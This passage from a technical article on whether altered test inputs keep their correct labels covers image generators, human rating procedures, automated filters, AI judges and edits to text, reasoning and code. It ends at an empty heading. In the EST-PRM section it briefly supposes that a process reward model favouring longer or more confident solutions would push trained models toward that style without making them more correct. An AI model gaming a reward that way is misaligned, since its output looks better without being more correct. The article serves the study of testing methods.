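Naming the class in the question makes it easier for raters to say yes. A rater who would have called an unclear bird a cock may still agree that it could be a hen. Showing the original next to the altered image probably has a stronger effect, because a rater who has just accepted that the original shows a volcano, for example, knows what to look for in the altered image.

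Even the two studies with the same question calculate validity differently. Riccio and Tonella exclude disputed images from the total, while Maryam and colleagues include them, so each disputed image lowers the score. DeepXplore's 77% validity on SVHN would be 52% by the second method. Merabishvili and colleagues instead measure the share of images that people accept as plausible members of the class. That share ranged from 44% to 80% on MNIST, depending on the truncation setting, and from 88% to 100% on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with about 25 images per setting.

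GIFTbench's diffusion version kept about 71% of the labels in its own study, with pizzas and teddy bears weighted equally, but 46% in the HyNeA study, which used the same two classes. The treatment of disputed images explains little of the difference, because counting them all as lost labels lowers the 71% only to about 69%. Weissl and colleagues tested newer and more accurate networks, which may have required larger changes to the images, but with four images, chance could account for the whole difference.

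The studies also target different wrong answers. Dunn and colleagues aimed each search at a class picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000, such as "goldfish" for a volcano. An image of a volcano can change a lot before people see it as a goldfish. Mimicry aims at the network's second choice, which may be a similar class, such as a cock for a hen or a 6 for a 5, so a smaller change can alter the true label. A fair comparison needs the same seed classes, network, kind of target and question to the raters.

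### What changes the label in each family

Riccio and Tonella trace invalid images to a different cause in each family of generators, and much of their explanation extends to lost labels.

**Pixel editing** ruins images by corrupting too many pixels. DeepXplore's light constraint brightened or darkened some digits until nothing was visible. The tested tools either had no limit on distance from the seed or limited only each single change, so small changes could add up. The accumulated changes usually make an image unreadable instead of turning it into something else. Among DeepXplore's MNIST images, 18 were invalid and only 6 showed a new digit. A limit on the total distance from the seed would therefore help this family most.

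**Latent changes** tend to have the opposite result. None of SINVAD's MNIST images were invalid, but 40 showed a new digit. A generative model has learned to draw plausible digits, so a step out of the region of the 5s often produces an equally clean 3 or 6. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to gaps in the latent space, where a small step can cause a sudden jump. They also note that SINVAD, unlike Feature Perturbations, does not keep its values within the training range.

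The range can be only part of the explanation. Feature Perturbations kept far more labels than SINVAD on SVHN, but slightly fewer on MNIST. A range wide enough for every digit in the training data also contains the paths from one digit to another, so it can exclude bizarre images and still let a 5 turn into another digit. Giving the model the class label doesn't guarantee that the image will keep it either. GIFTbench's GAN receives the label for every image but kept only 5 of 22 labels on CIFAR-10.

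How closely the final image resembles the first seems to matter more. HyNeA penalises pixel differences from the first image throughout its search. Weissl and colleagues measured structural similarity between the first and final images, where 1 means identical. HyNeA averaged between 0.74 and 0.78 on the three ImageNet classifiers, GIFTbench between 0.35 and 0.57, and Mimicry about 0.2. The tools rank in the same order for how often they keep the label. Three tools are too few to prove a connection, but this is the order one would expect if changing an image too much makes its original label wrong.

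**Descriptions** fail when they leave out what people need to recognise the object. DeepJanus kept 93% of the labels on MNIST, where a few curves capture nearly everything about a digit. For SVHN, Riccio and Tonella used the same kind of drawing, which reduced colour photographs to black-and-white outlines. Of the 76 undisputed images, 46 were valid, and only 4 of those still showed a 5. The conversion may have destroyed many of these labels before DeepJanus moved any control points. A tester can check for this by converting some seeds into descriptions and back without altering them, then asking people what they see.

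### What a search for failures selects

All these studies rated images that a search had selected because the model's answer differed from the seed's label. The answer can differ because the model made an error or because the alteration changed the image's correct label. The share of images that keep the seed's label can therefore be far lower among these failures than among all the images a generator makes.

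Suppose a generator alters images at random. Let a be the share whose label changes, m the share of label-keeping images that the model gets wrong, and g the share of label-changing images on which the model drops the old answer. Leaving unreadable images aside, the share of failures that kept their label is

(1 − a)·m ÷ [(1 − a)·m + a·g].

If the alterations change only 0.7% of the labels, and the model errs on 1% of the other images and always drops its old answer when the label changes, then 59% of the images that change the model's answer keep their label. This is almost exactly SINVAD's rate on MNIST, even though 99.3% of all the altered images in this example keep their label. If the model instead errs on 10% of the label-keeping images, the same alterations give 93%. A published rate of kept labels therefore depends on both the generator and the model it tested, and does not carry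 over to a better or worse model.

A guided search strengthens the effect, because its score also favours images that are turning into another class. The search also stops as soon as the model's answer changes, so the reported image lies just across the model's border between two classes. If that border is roughly where people would put it, they will be unsure about the image too. Chen and colleagues' tool, Detect, gives such images a new label if the altered feature is relevant to the task.

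The label is more likely to change when the model handles the seed well, because the search has to alter the seed more. Dunn and colleagues gradually loosened their limit on the size of the change until the network gave the target answer. When they could alter every layer of BigGAN, the average size needed was 4.2 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 36 for the more accurate EfficientNet, and 35 and 36 for two adversarially trained networks. A limit that preserves labels when testing the ResNet-50 could leave hardly any failures to find in the other networks, and raising it changes more labels. Dunn and colleagues describe this trade-off and conclude that only human labelling, or changes that cannot alter the class, would remove the label errors completely.

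The time allowed for the search also affects how often the label holds. Riccio and Tonella set no time limit because they wanted a full set of failures from every tool. If a tool has to produce 100 failures from a network that reads 5s well, it keeps changing the images until the network's answer changes, and by then some of them are no longer 5s. Stopping earlier would yield fewer failures, but probably a larger share of them would be real errors.

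Because of the same selection, hardly any of the rated images were passes, meaning altered images on which the model's answer stayed the same. These studies therefore give no estimate of how often a model kept the old answer after the correct label had changed. To count such missed failures, a tester has to show people a sample of the passes.

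## Checking the label with people and with automated filters

Altering an input may have changed its correct label whether the test reported a failure or a pass, so people should check a sample of each. Their answers depend partly on how the tester asks the question.

### A procedure for human raters

These steps combine good practice from several published studies:

1. **Fix the rules first.** Decide on the number of images, the number of raters per image and the agreement rule before anyone sees an image. Otherwise it is tempting to pick whichever rule gives the better result.
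2. **Mix the images.** Put altered failures, altered passes and unaltered seeds in one pool and shuffle it for each rater. Nobody should see both a seed and its altered copy.
3. **Hide the seed's label and the model's answer.** Ask "Which digit is this?", not "Is this a 5?"
4. **Offer every class, plus "none of these" and "unsure".** The first means that the image shows no digit, the second that the rater cannot decide, for example between a 5 and a 6.
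5. **Add attention checks.** These are images with an obvious answer. Discard the answers of anyone who gets one wrong.
6. **Lock the answers** before comparing them with the seeds' labels.

Hiding the labels matters because people easily accept a suggested answer. In *OmniTaskonomy* (2026), three AI models sorted questions about pictures by the visual skill each one tests, such as counting. Human reviewers saw the category the models had chosen and accepted it in 378 of 400 judgements. They might have picked most of the same categories without seeing the models' choices, but this design gives no way to tell. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a stricter design. Two people labelled a model's replies without knowing what two AI judges had decided, and a third person settled the 99 cases where the two people disagreed, without seeing either person's label. Nobody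 opened the key until all the labels were final.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many for a rater to choose from. A fixed list of perhaps 20, including obvious lookalikes, would reveal less to the rater than Riccio and Tonella's four options, which included both the seed's class and the network's prediction.

People's labels for the unaltered seeds show how often they already disagree with the recorded label. If people give the recorded label to 90% of the seeds but only 60% of the altered copies, the alteration accounts for about 30 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement on the copies.

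Some responses to online surveys are also invalid. Riccio and Tonella admitted only workers with an approval rate above 95% and still needed an attention check in every survey. In one survey by Weissl and colleagues, only 71.6% of the responses were valid, so a tester should recruit more people than needed.

Some tasks need expert raters. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company whose network detects defects in photographs of power-line equipment. The company had added rain, fog and snow to pictures from South Korea to simulate Canadian weather. Two labellers, after about three hours of training, rejected pictures with heavy distortion or invented objects, but they could not tell whether a cracked insulator still looked cracked. Experts from the company therefore reviewed every picture the labellers had passed. Of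 the 6,493 pictures in the final set, 54.2% were valid.

### When the raters disagree

Suppose an altered 5 has an almost closed lower loop. Three of four people call it a 6, with low confidence, and the fourth is confident that it is a 5. Three published rules give different verdicts:

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Two raters must agree (Riccio and Tonella) | 6 or no verdict, depending on which two people the tester asked |
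| At least 70% must agree (Tramèr and colleagues) | 6, with 75% of the votes |
| Two raters, or one confident person, must give the original label (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 5 |

If the model under test classified the same picture as a 6, the picture counts as a false alarm under the 70% rule but as a real error under the confident-rater rule. With two raters, it may drop out of the results.

How strict a rule is depends on the number of raters. With three raters, "at least 70%" requires all three to agree, while with five it requires four. The confident-rater rule becomes more lenient as the panel grows. If each person independently has a 10% chance of confidently choosing the original label, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three people and 65% with ten.

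Two raters can also agree by chance on an unclear image. If 70% of people would read it as a 6 and 30% as a 5, two random raters both answer 5 in 9% of cases, and the image then counts as a clear 5. Requiring four out of five raters to agree reduces this to about 3%. The four-out-of-five rule is a reasonable default for a test suite, provided the tester reports how many images had no clear label.

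For two raters, the usual version of kappa is Cohen's:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters each answer "label kept" for 90% of the images, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance. An observed agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5. The two power-line labellers reached a kappa of 0.69, and Ghobari and colleagues discarded the pictures on which they disagreed, about 13% of the set. A low kappa can mean that either the instructions or the images are unclear. If the raters agree on the unaltered seeds but not on the altered copies, the images are more likely to be the cause.

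### How many images to check

To estimate the share p of labels that survived, to within a margin m at 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

images. Nobody knows p beforehand, but p = 0.5 gives the largest n and is therefore the safe choice. A margin of 10 percentage points takes 97 images, and a margin of 5 points takes 385. If the raters are likely to dispute a quarter of the images, the tester should start with 130 to end up with 97 verdicts. With five raters and ten seconds per answer, that is less than two hours of labelling in total.

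The tester needs a sample of this size for each group that gets a separate figure, such as failures made from 5s. Adding raters does not make up for having too few images. Altered copies of the same seed tend to succeed or fail together, so it is better to draw one copy from each seed.

By Wilson's interval, a tester needs a sample of 73 images with no changed labels to show that at least 95% of the labels hold, and 381 to show 99%. Finding rare missed failures also takes a large sample. If the correct label has changed in 1% of the passes, a random sample of 97 passes has a 38% chance of containing no such case.

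### Filters based on resemblance to the training data

People can check a few hundred images, but a generator may produce many thousands. Two automated filters, SelfOracle and DAIV, try to reject invalid images by checking how well a variational autoencoder (VAE) can encode and rebuild them. The tester trains the VAE on the same images as the model under test. It learns to rebuild images of that kind well and usually does worse on unfamiliar ones. For an image x with W × H pixels and C colour values per pixel, and its reconstruction x̂, the reconstruction error is

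e = Σ(x − x̂)² ÷ (W·H·C).

SelfOracle rejects an image if e exceeds a threshold θ. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed it to warn a self-driving car of unfamiliar conditions before a crash. It sets the threshold as follows:

1. Compute e for every training image.
2. Fit a Gamma distribution to these errors. This is a family of skewed curves for positive numbers, with density f(e) = β^α e^(α−1) exp(−βe) ÷ Γ(α). Here α sets the shape of the curve, β sets its scale, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total area 1.
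3. Choose the share r of ordinary images that the filter may wrongly reject. Stocco and Calzana call this the false-alarm rate, meaning mistakes by the filter, not by the test.
4. Set θ so that a share r of the curve lies above it: θ = F⁻¹(1 − r), where F(e) is the share below e.

In their example, α is 15 and β is 392, so the average error is 15 ÷ 392 ≈ 0.038. θ is about 0.065 for r = 1% and would be about 0.086 for r = 0.01%, the rate that Riccio and Tonella used. The tester controls how many ordinary images the filter rejects, but not how many unreadable ones it accepts, because the calculation uses no unreadable images.

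DAIV, short for distribution-aware input validation, uses a second dataset to fill that gap. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, use a VAE that gives a mean and a spread for each rebuilt pixel. From these, DAIV computes how probable the original image is, and it rejects images with a low value. To find the threshold, the tester needs "anomalous" images of the same size that show different things, such as clothes for a digit task. The tester scores both datasets, tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure:

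F = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

P is the share of rejected images that are anomalous, and R is the share of anomalous images that the filter rejects. With the best threshold for MNIST, DAIV rejected 0.3% of real digits and accepted 1.42% of images of clothes. With CIFAR-10 as the anomalous set, it rejected 2.4% of real house numbers and accepted 6.19% of CIFAR-10 images.

Telling a digit from a shirt is much easier than telling a readable 5 from a ruined one, so these low error rates don't carry over to altered images. How well the method works also depends on the pair of datasets. Dola and colleagues warn that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to pictures from CIFAR-10 itself.

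### How often the filters agree with people

Riccio and Tonella compared both filters with their human raters, leaving out the images on which the raters disagreed. The filters agreed with the raters 78% of the time on average across the three datasets, and SelfOracle's agreement rate was about 7 percentage points higher than DAIV's. The last column of the table below, calculated from the human verdicts, shows how often a filter that accepted every image would have agreed with the raters.

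| Dataset | DAIV | SelfOracle | Accept every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 67% | 83% | 96% |
| SVHN | 70% | 76% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 87% | 87% | 87% |

Accepting every image would have matched people's judgments about 88% of the time, more often than either filter did. Most of the images were valid, so rejecting valid images could lower a filter's agreement with people much more than rejecting invalid ones could raise it. People could not recognise a digit in 19 of the MNIST images, and both filters accepted all 19.

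Most of the digits the filters rejected were readable. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 undisputed digits from DLFuzz, all of which people could read. These digits have faint background noise, which people ignore, but the VAE was trained only on digits with a plain black background. SelfOracle accepted all 99 in the same comparison, but another count in the paper shows it accepting only 85 of DLFuzz's 100 digits, so its lead may be smaller. DAIV also rejected 65 of DeepXplore's 75 readable digits and accepted all 18 unreadable ones.

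Dola and colleagues built DAIV into DeepXplore's search, which then produced 5.6 times as many valid MNIST tests. The result above also affects how to read this increase, because "valid" meant that DAIV had accepted the test.

On ImageNet the filters were too permissive and accepted every picture, including six in which people saw no real object or nothing they could recognize. The dataset is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to rebuild almost any texture or edge, even in a meaningless patchwork. Celebrity faces, the anomalous set for DAIV, share many of those textures and edges, so their scores overlapped with ImageNet's and no threshold separated the two sets well. Riccio and Tonella suggest also training the filters on slightly noisy images and adding information from people about what the images mean.

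Neither remedy would reveal a 5 that has become a normal 6. The filter receives the altered image without the seed or its label and compares it with training data that contains thousands of 6s, so it would give an untouched 6 the same score. DAIV accepted at least 38 of the 40 SINVAD images from MNIST in which people had seen a new digit. On SVHN, both filters accepted all 61 images in which the 5 had become another digit. A tester could train a separate VAE on 5s alone, but it might still rebuild a 6 quite well because the two digits share most of their strokes.

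### Comparing the altered image with its seed

Similarity scores compare a test image with its seed. Some compare pixels or local structure, while perceptual scores compare the features that a trained network extracts from the two images. Mzoughi and colleagues used a perceptual score, LPIPS, to measure how natural test images look.

Ghobari and colleagues checked 12 such scores and the VAE's reconstruction error against human verdicts. On the power-line pictures, the best score, which compared network features, had a correlation of 0.78 with validity, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. On a set of CIFAR-10 photographs, the same score had a correlation of 0.01. The VAE's error had almost no correlation with validity on either dataset (0.02 and −0.09), which Ghobari and colleagues attribute to using one VAE design for two very different datasets.

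The CIFAR-10 result is more relevant here because a picture in that set counted as valid only if people gave it the same label as the original, "car" or "not car". No score did better than −0.28. Some of the changed labels may be mistakes, though, since people had at most 200 milliseconds per picture.

Because no single score worked everywhere, Ghobari and colleagues combined all 13 in a tool called HiL-TV. People first label some of the image pairs, and a simple classifier learns to predict their labels from the scores. The classifier then labels the pairs it is confident about. People label a batch of the rest, the classifier trains again with the new labels, and this repeats until every pair is labeled.

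For the power-line pictures, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy with people labelling 19.5% of the pairs. For the CIFAR-10 pairs, people had to label 48.8% to reach the same accuracy and 82.1% to reach 99%. These accuracies include the pairs that people labelled, which count as correct. At 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the classifier was therefore wrong on about 8% of the pairs that people did not label. Accepting every pair would have been wrong in 19.3% of cases.

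A similarity limit is easier to justify when the kind of change is fixed. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Marsso and colleagues had 2,000 people look for cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and brightness, and estimated from their answers how much visual change people tolerate. Frost can hide a car but is unlikely to turn it into a truck, so a limit on the amount of frost makes sense. But a search that may change any pixel can add a single stroke that turns a 5 into a different digit while barely changing the similarity score.

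Weissl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between human ratings of realism and FID, a score that compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. FID may therefore help a tester choose settings for a generator. But it is a single number for the whole set, so a tester can't use it to find the individual images whose original label no longer holds.

### Other models as judges

A second classifier can check directly whether the original label still holds for each altered image, but it may make the same mistakes as the model under test. Suppose a test reports 100 failures, of which 60 are real errors and 40 are false alarms. A second classifier that is wrong on 5% of each group, independently of the tested model, discards 3 real errors and keeps 2 false alarms. One that shares half of the tested model's errors discards 30 real errors. The remaining list still looks clean because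 it contains perhaps 2 false alarms, but half of the real errors are missing.

A filter network's high accuracy on ordinary photographs does little to ensure that it labels altered images correctly, because the search selects images that are hard for networks to classify. In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, a network that was not used to design the changes still gave the answer they favored far more often than people did.

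*DifFRACT* (2026) used a vision-language model to label generated images, giving it the same instructions as human annotators. In four of five experiments with three annotators, the model agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with one another. In experiments with one annotator, agreement ranged from 81% to 99.7% on colours and negation, but was 72% on counting objects and 63% on reflections. The model judged that a reflection had disappeared in 16 of 85 pictures, while the annotator judged that it had in 44.

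A judge can also err mostly in one direction. Human raters in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found that 24.6% of the replies described something other than the picture shown, without indicating any problem. The two AI judges put the figure at 39.0% and 49.0%. Part of the gap arose because one judge's rules counted garbled replies and the human raters' rules did not. A tester who lets people answer "none of these" should give the judge the same option, defined in the same words.

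*VRIQ* (2026) reports better agreement. GPT-5.2 judged whether 1,045 written descriptions of visual puzzles were correct and matched people on 92.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.86. GPT-5.2 had also drafted the reference descriptions, so the researchers added a judge from a different model family, Claude Opus 4.8, in case GPT-5.2 was biased towards its own work.

Of these comparisons with people, only the one by Bartoldson and colleagues used images altered by a search to fool a classifier. In it, GPT-4 gave the original label much less often than people did. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, so that measurement is out of date, but the newer results on colours and puzzles don't show that the gap has closed.

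A tester who uses a model as a judge should therefore choose one from a different family than the model under test and hide the same information from the judge as from people. People should then check every image the judge gives a new label, and a random sample of the others. The first group will include real errors that the judge has mistaken for false alarms. Only the random sample can reveal cases where the correct label has changed but both models still give the old one.

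## Text and program code

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and changing one character can stop a program from running, while most photographs look the same after one pixel changes. Testers of language and code models still reuse the original input's label after an edit, but they can't rely on the edit being invisible, so they have to justify the label by the kind of edit and the task.

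### Why small edits are riskier in text

A pixel can change by a hundredth of its range, but the smallest edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole character, which is enough to turn "now" into "not". Limiting the number of changed characters or words is therefore a poor way to restrict perturbations, because it would allow "not" to be deleted from a question but rule out a complete rewording with the same meaning.

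Replacing a word with a near-synonym can also preserve the correct answer in one task but change it in another. Cho and colleagues replace "tallest" with "highest" in "What's the tallest building?", and the correct answer stays the same. They also replace "great" with "superb" in "The movie was great", but their sentiment task asks for a numerical score, and "superb" may well deserve a higher one, as with "good" and "excellent" earlier.

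Some metamorphic relations in the catalogue require opposite results in different tasks. Changing the tense should not change the answer in sentiment analysis but should change it in question answering. Even within sentiment analysis, one relation requires the same score after capital and small letters are swapped, while another requires a stronger score when nouns and adjectives are in capitals. If a review is all in small letters, the swap puts everything in capitals, including the nouns and adjectives, so the two relations require different results for very similar texts.

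Spelling mistakes seem less likely to change the correct label because readers correct most of them without thinking. But Cho and colleagues give an example of an edit that changed too much, turning "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" Some people would guess the word from the rest of the question. Others would reasonably ask what it meant, but a model that did so would fail the test.

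The tested models sometimes answered severely garbled inputs better than seemed possible, perhaps because the datasets were in their training data. If people cannot read a question, a correct answer to it is not evidence that the model can handle misspelt text.

### Half a million tests of language models

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language, and collected 191 relations covering 24 tasks. They implemented 36 of these and ran 561,267 tests on three models: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tests covered four tasks:

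- answering questions about a passage
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another
- scoring sentiment
- naming the relation between two people or things in a text

On average, 18% of the tests failed. The failure rate was 12% for question answering and 32% for naming relations, and it ranged from 0% to 80% across the 36 metamorphic relations.

Three of the researchers divided up 967 of the failures (937 in the paper's introduction) and compared the inputs and answers to check whether the errors were real. They judged that 62% were. The sample contained about three failures for each combination of model, task and relation, so relations that failed often counted no more than those that rarely failed. The 62% is therefore an average over kinds of test, and the share of real errors among all the reported failures could be higher or lower.

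The false alarms had two main causes:

- **Faulty input changes.** The edit changed the correct answer although the test required it to stay the same, as a bad misspelling can. In tests that require a new answer, the edit sometimes changed too little. Faulty edits were the commonest cause of false alarms.
- **Faulty output comparison.** The two answers agreed, but the program that compared them did not recognise this. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from different ways of saying that the answer was unknown. For naming relations, 24% came from answers that differed but were both correct. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

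The second cause did not occur in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because the model must choose one of three fixed words. A tester can avoid many comparison faults by asking for answers in a fixed format. For free text, Cho and colleagues used a similarity score to compare answers. They chose cut-offs that kept 75% of the real errors in a preliminary sample, accepting the loss of the rest to get fewer false alarms.

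Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so repeating a failed test can help show whether the failure is a false alarm. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Among the failures they had inspected, 21% of the real errors failed in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty edits and at most 11% of those caused by faulty comparison. Failures caused by faulty edits tend to recur because the edit is the same in every run. Repetition therefore helps filter out false alarms from faulty comparison, but keeping only the most consistent failures retains a larger share of the false alarms from faulty edits than of the real errors.

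The experiment also shows why the seed's own label is still useful. In about 27% of the tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the test passed, often because the model made a similar mistake on both inputs. The original answer was right and the test passed in 53% of all tests, and the original answer was right but the test failed in 11%. If the tester first drops the seeds that the model gets wrong, about 11 ÷ (53 + 11) = 17% of the remaining tests fail.

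All three models are several generations old, so the 18% failure rate does not describe current ones. The faults in the edits are less dated, because a misspelling that makes a question unreadable does so whichever model is tested. These faults may matter more now, because false alarms make up a larger share of the failures reported for better models. If a newer model made a fifth as many real errors but triggered all the same false alarms, real errors would make up only about a quarter of its reported failures, instead of 62%.

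### How newer studies check their edits

Researchers have known for years that adversarial edits to text often change the correct label. In 2021, Boxin Wang and colleagues used 14 attack methods to build the benchmark *Adversarial GLUE* and found that about 90% of the resulting examples either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators as well. Because those methods searched for edits that fooled a model, they tended to select edits that changed the correct answer, as image searches do. Many newer tools apply fixed or random edits without such a search, so more of the original labels should still hold.

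*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, first released in March 2026) edits the questions in existing benchmarks and measures how much a model's results change. The edits include typing errors, extra spaces, added quotation marks and paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues count an edit as meaning-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. This definition amounts to label preservation, and it is more useful to a tester than general similarity of meaning.

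They checked the four riskiest kinds of edit most closely: typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words. By default, the tool gives each word a 50% chance of being misspelt but leaves equations unchanged. Three experts labelled 35 edited questions for each kind of edit in each of six benchmarks, or 840 in all. GPT-5 judged 100 for each combination, or 2,400 in all, and found five whose original answer no longer held, which gives the reported preservation rate of 99.8%. In those five, the edit had damaged something the answer depended on. For instance, splitting the phrase "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous.

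The human results suggest that 99.8% is too high. GPT-5's labels matched the experts' on 94% of the questions that both labelled. Since GPT-5 rarely labelled an answer as changed, most of the other 6% must be questions where the experts did. The experts' estimate of the preservation rate for these four kinds of edit is therefore probably closer to 94%.

This difference greatly affects how many reported failures are real errors. Suppose a model errs on 5% of the questions whose correct answer stays the same after editing, and always changes its answer when the correct one changes. If 0.2% of the edits change the correct answer, 96% of the reported failures are real errors, but if 6% of the edits do, only 44% are.

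The most damaging word-level edit lowered accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 9.3 for GPT-5, averaged over the six benchmarks. If the original answer no longer held for 6% of the questions, part of those drops would come from the test rather than the models.

Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the paraphrases, and three experts rated them from 1 to 5. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers included deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to check that the raters used the whole scale consistently.

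Romanou and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on inputs with pairs of edits, and its accuracy fell by up to about 45%. The order of the two edits affected the result. Checks on single edits are weak evidence that the label still holds after two, because a word that is readable after either a typing error or a split may not be readable after both.

### Asking a model whether the meaning survived

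IBM has released a service that applies one text edit per request from a catalogue of 68. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes the service and reports how often a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, found that the edited text had kept its meaning. Formatting changes, padding and changes between equivalent conventions, such as straight and curly quotation marks, all scored 1.00. Word-level edits, which include typing errors, synonyms, missing apostrophes and confusions such as "their" for "there", scored 0.74.

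The scores come from edits to just six source texts. Tran treats them as a demonstration that the check works, not as reliable rates for each edit. The scores are consistent with common sense about which edits need the most checking.

A judge may approve an edit just because the two texts are nearly identical, so Tran also reports edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed. A high meaning score is more informative when the text has changed substantially. As a check, Tran also gave the judge edits meant to change the content, and their meaning scores averaged 0.15.

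However, the judge was asked whether an edit changed the text's meaning, while a tester needs to know whether it changed the correct answer. Some edits put an emotional sentence before a question, such as one saying how eager the writer is to know. The judge often marked these edits as changing the message, although the correct answer stayed the same. The judge also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", even though "Paris" is very unlikely to answer a "why" question. A tester should therefore give the judge the task and the original answer, and ask whether that answer is still correct for the edited text.

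Even in a group with a lower score, some failures are real errors. One edit changed a science question to "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", and the model's answer changed from "wind" to "snow". This was a real error because a reader can easily see that "off" should be "of".

### Why similar embeddings do not settle the matter

Many tools measure meaning with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For embeddings u and v it is

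cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. Romanou and colleagues found an average of 0.962 between the original questions and their edited versions, leaving out paraphrases, and took this as further support for their edits.

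A crude embedding that just counts words is enough to show the problem. Take "Which of the following is not a form of precipitation?" and delete "not". The original contains "of" twice and eight other words once, so its squared length is 4 + 8 = 12. The shortened question has a squared length of 11, and the product of the two lists is also 11. The similarity is

11 ÷ √(12 × 11) ≈ 0.957,

although "wind" is no longer a correct answer. Now compare the original with "Name the one that isn't precipitation", which asks for the same thing. They share only "the" and "precipitation", and the similarity is 0.24.

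A trained network recognises paraphrases far better than a word count does, and it reacts to "not" to some extent. But it still encodes the whole text as one list of numbers, and the word that decides the answer is only one of many influences on those numbers. Its influence tends to shrink as the text gets longer. When texts are compared by word counts, deleting "not" from a text of 100 different words leaves a similarity of 0.995 to the original.

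Thousands of edits with a mean similarity of 0.962 could also include many reversed answers. Tran found that cosine similarity had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the judge's verdicts, so it is related to meaning, but too loosely for approving individual edits. It is better used to decide which reported failures people should check first. Cho and colleagues suggest ranking the failures by similarity and by the kind of edit, so that people spend less time on likely false alarms.

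### Edits to written-out reasoning

The label may depend on more than the final answer. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a maths problem. Developers use these scores to train other models, so a reward model that gives higher scores to longer or more confident solutions could make those models' solutions longer or more confident without making them more correct.

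The researchers edited solutions in three ways. They added steps that repeated or checked earlier ones, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, and inserted phrases such as "clearly". Three annotators examined 500 edited solutions without knowing which edit each one contained or how the models had scored it.

| Edit | Final answer kept | Reasoning still valid | Invalid edits |
|---|---|---|---|
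| Added steps | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Changed order | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Reordering the steps was the riskiest edit because the program that worked out which steps depended on each other made mistakes, so a solution might use a number before calculating it. If the sample was split evenly between the three edits, the 95% interval for the 11.3% runs from about 7% to 17%.

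The first two columns of percentages correspond to different labels. Shihab and colleagues label a solution by whether its final answer is correct, and by that standard about 6% of the reordered solutions were faulty. The stricter figure of 11.3% is the right one for this test, because the models under test score the steps, and a solution whose steps no longer make sense deserves a lower score even if its final answer is correct.

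The researchers removed the solutions that the annotators had rejected. But the annotators had not checked most of the 4,687 solutions in the final test, so some faulty reorderings probably remain. In one of the main results, reordering lowered the correlation between score and correctness by 0.152, from 0.381, for a model called Math-Shepherd. Some of that fall may be a reasonable response to broken solutions.

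### When equal behaviour means an equal label

Program code has an advantage over ordinary language because the rules of a programming language define exactly what a program does. A tester can rename a variable throughout a function, or turn one kind of loop into another, and explain precisely why the results stay the same. The tester can then reuse the original label if the rewrite keeps the program's behaviour and the label depends only on that behaviour.

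The second claim is true by definition in some tasks. A detector of semantic code clones decides whether two pieces of code do the same job, however differently they are written. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) assembled 51 rewrites for testing such detectors. Each rewrite has conditions for its use. For example, a tool may swap two statements only if they are independent of each other.

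The researchers tested 14 detectors on three datasets. Of the 25 combinations of dataset and conventional detector that began with an F-measure above 90%, 21 lost at least 10 percentage points when the researchers applied all 51 rewrites together. If the rewrites keep the code's behaviour, those losses reflect real errors. As with images, the amount of change was a poor guide to its effect. More edits did not always cause a larger loss, and two ways of making the same kind of change, at the same places and with the same number of edits, could lead a detector to misjudge different pairs.

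The same rewrites can change the correct label if the task is to name the type of a code clone. Type 1 clones differ only in comments and layout, while Type 2 clones can also differ in variable names. Renaming a variable can therefore turn a Type 1 pair into a Type 2 pair, even though the program behaves exactly as before.

Security labels need particular care because an edit can remove a vulnerability without changing a program's results in normal use. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 94 supposedly meaning-preserving rewrites from 28 publications. One of them adds checks on a function's inputs. Missing input checks are a common cause of security holes, so this edit could make a vulnerable function safe. A test that kept the label "vulnerable" would then count a model's correct answer as an error.

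### Rewrites that changed the program

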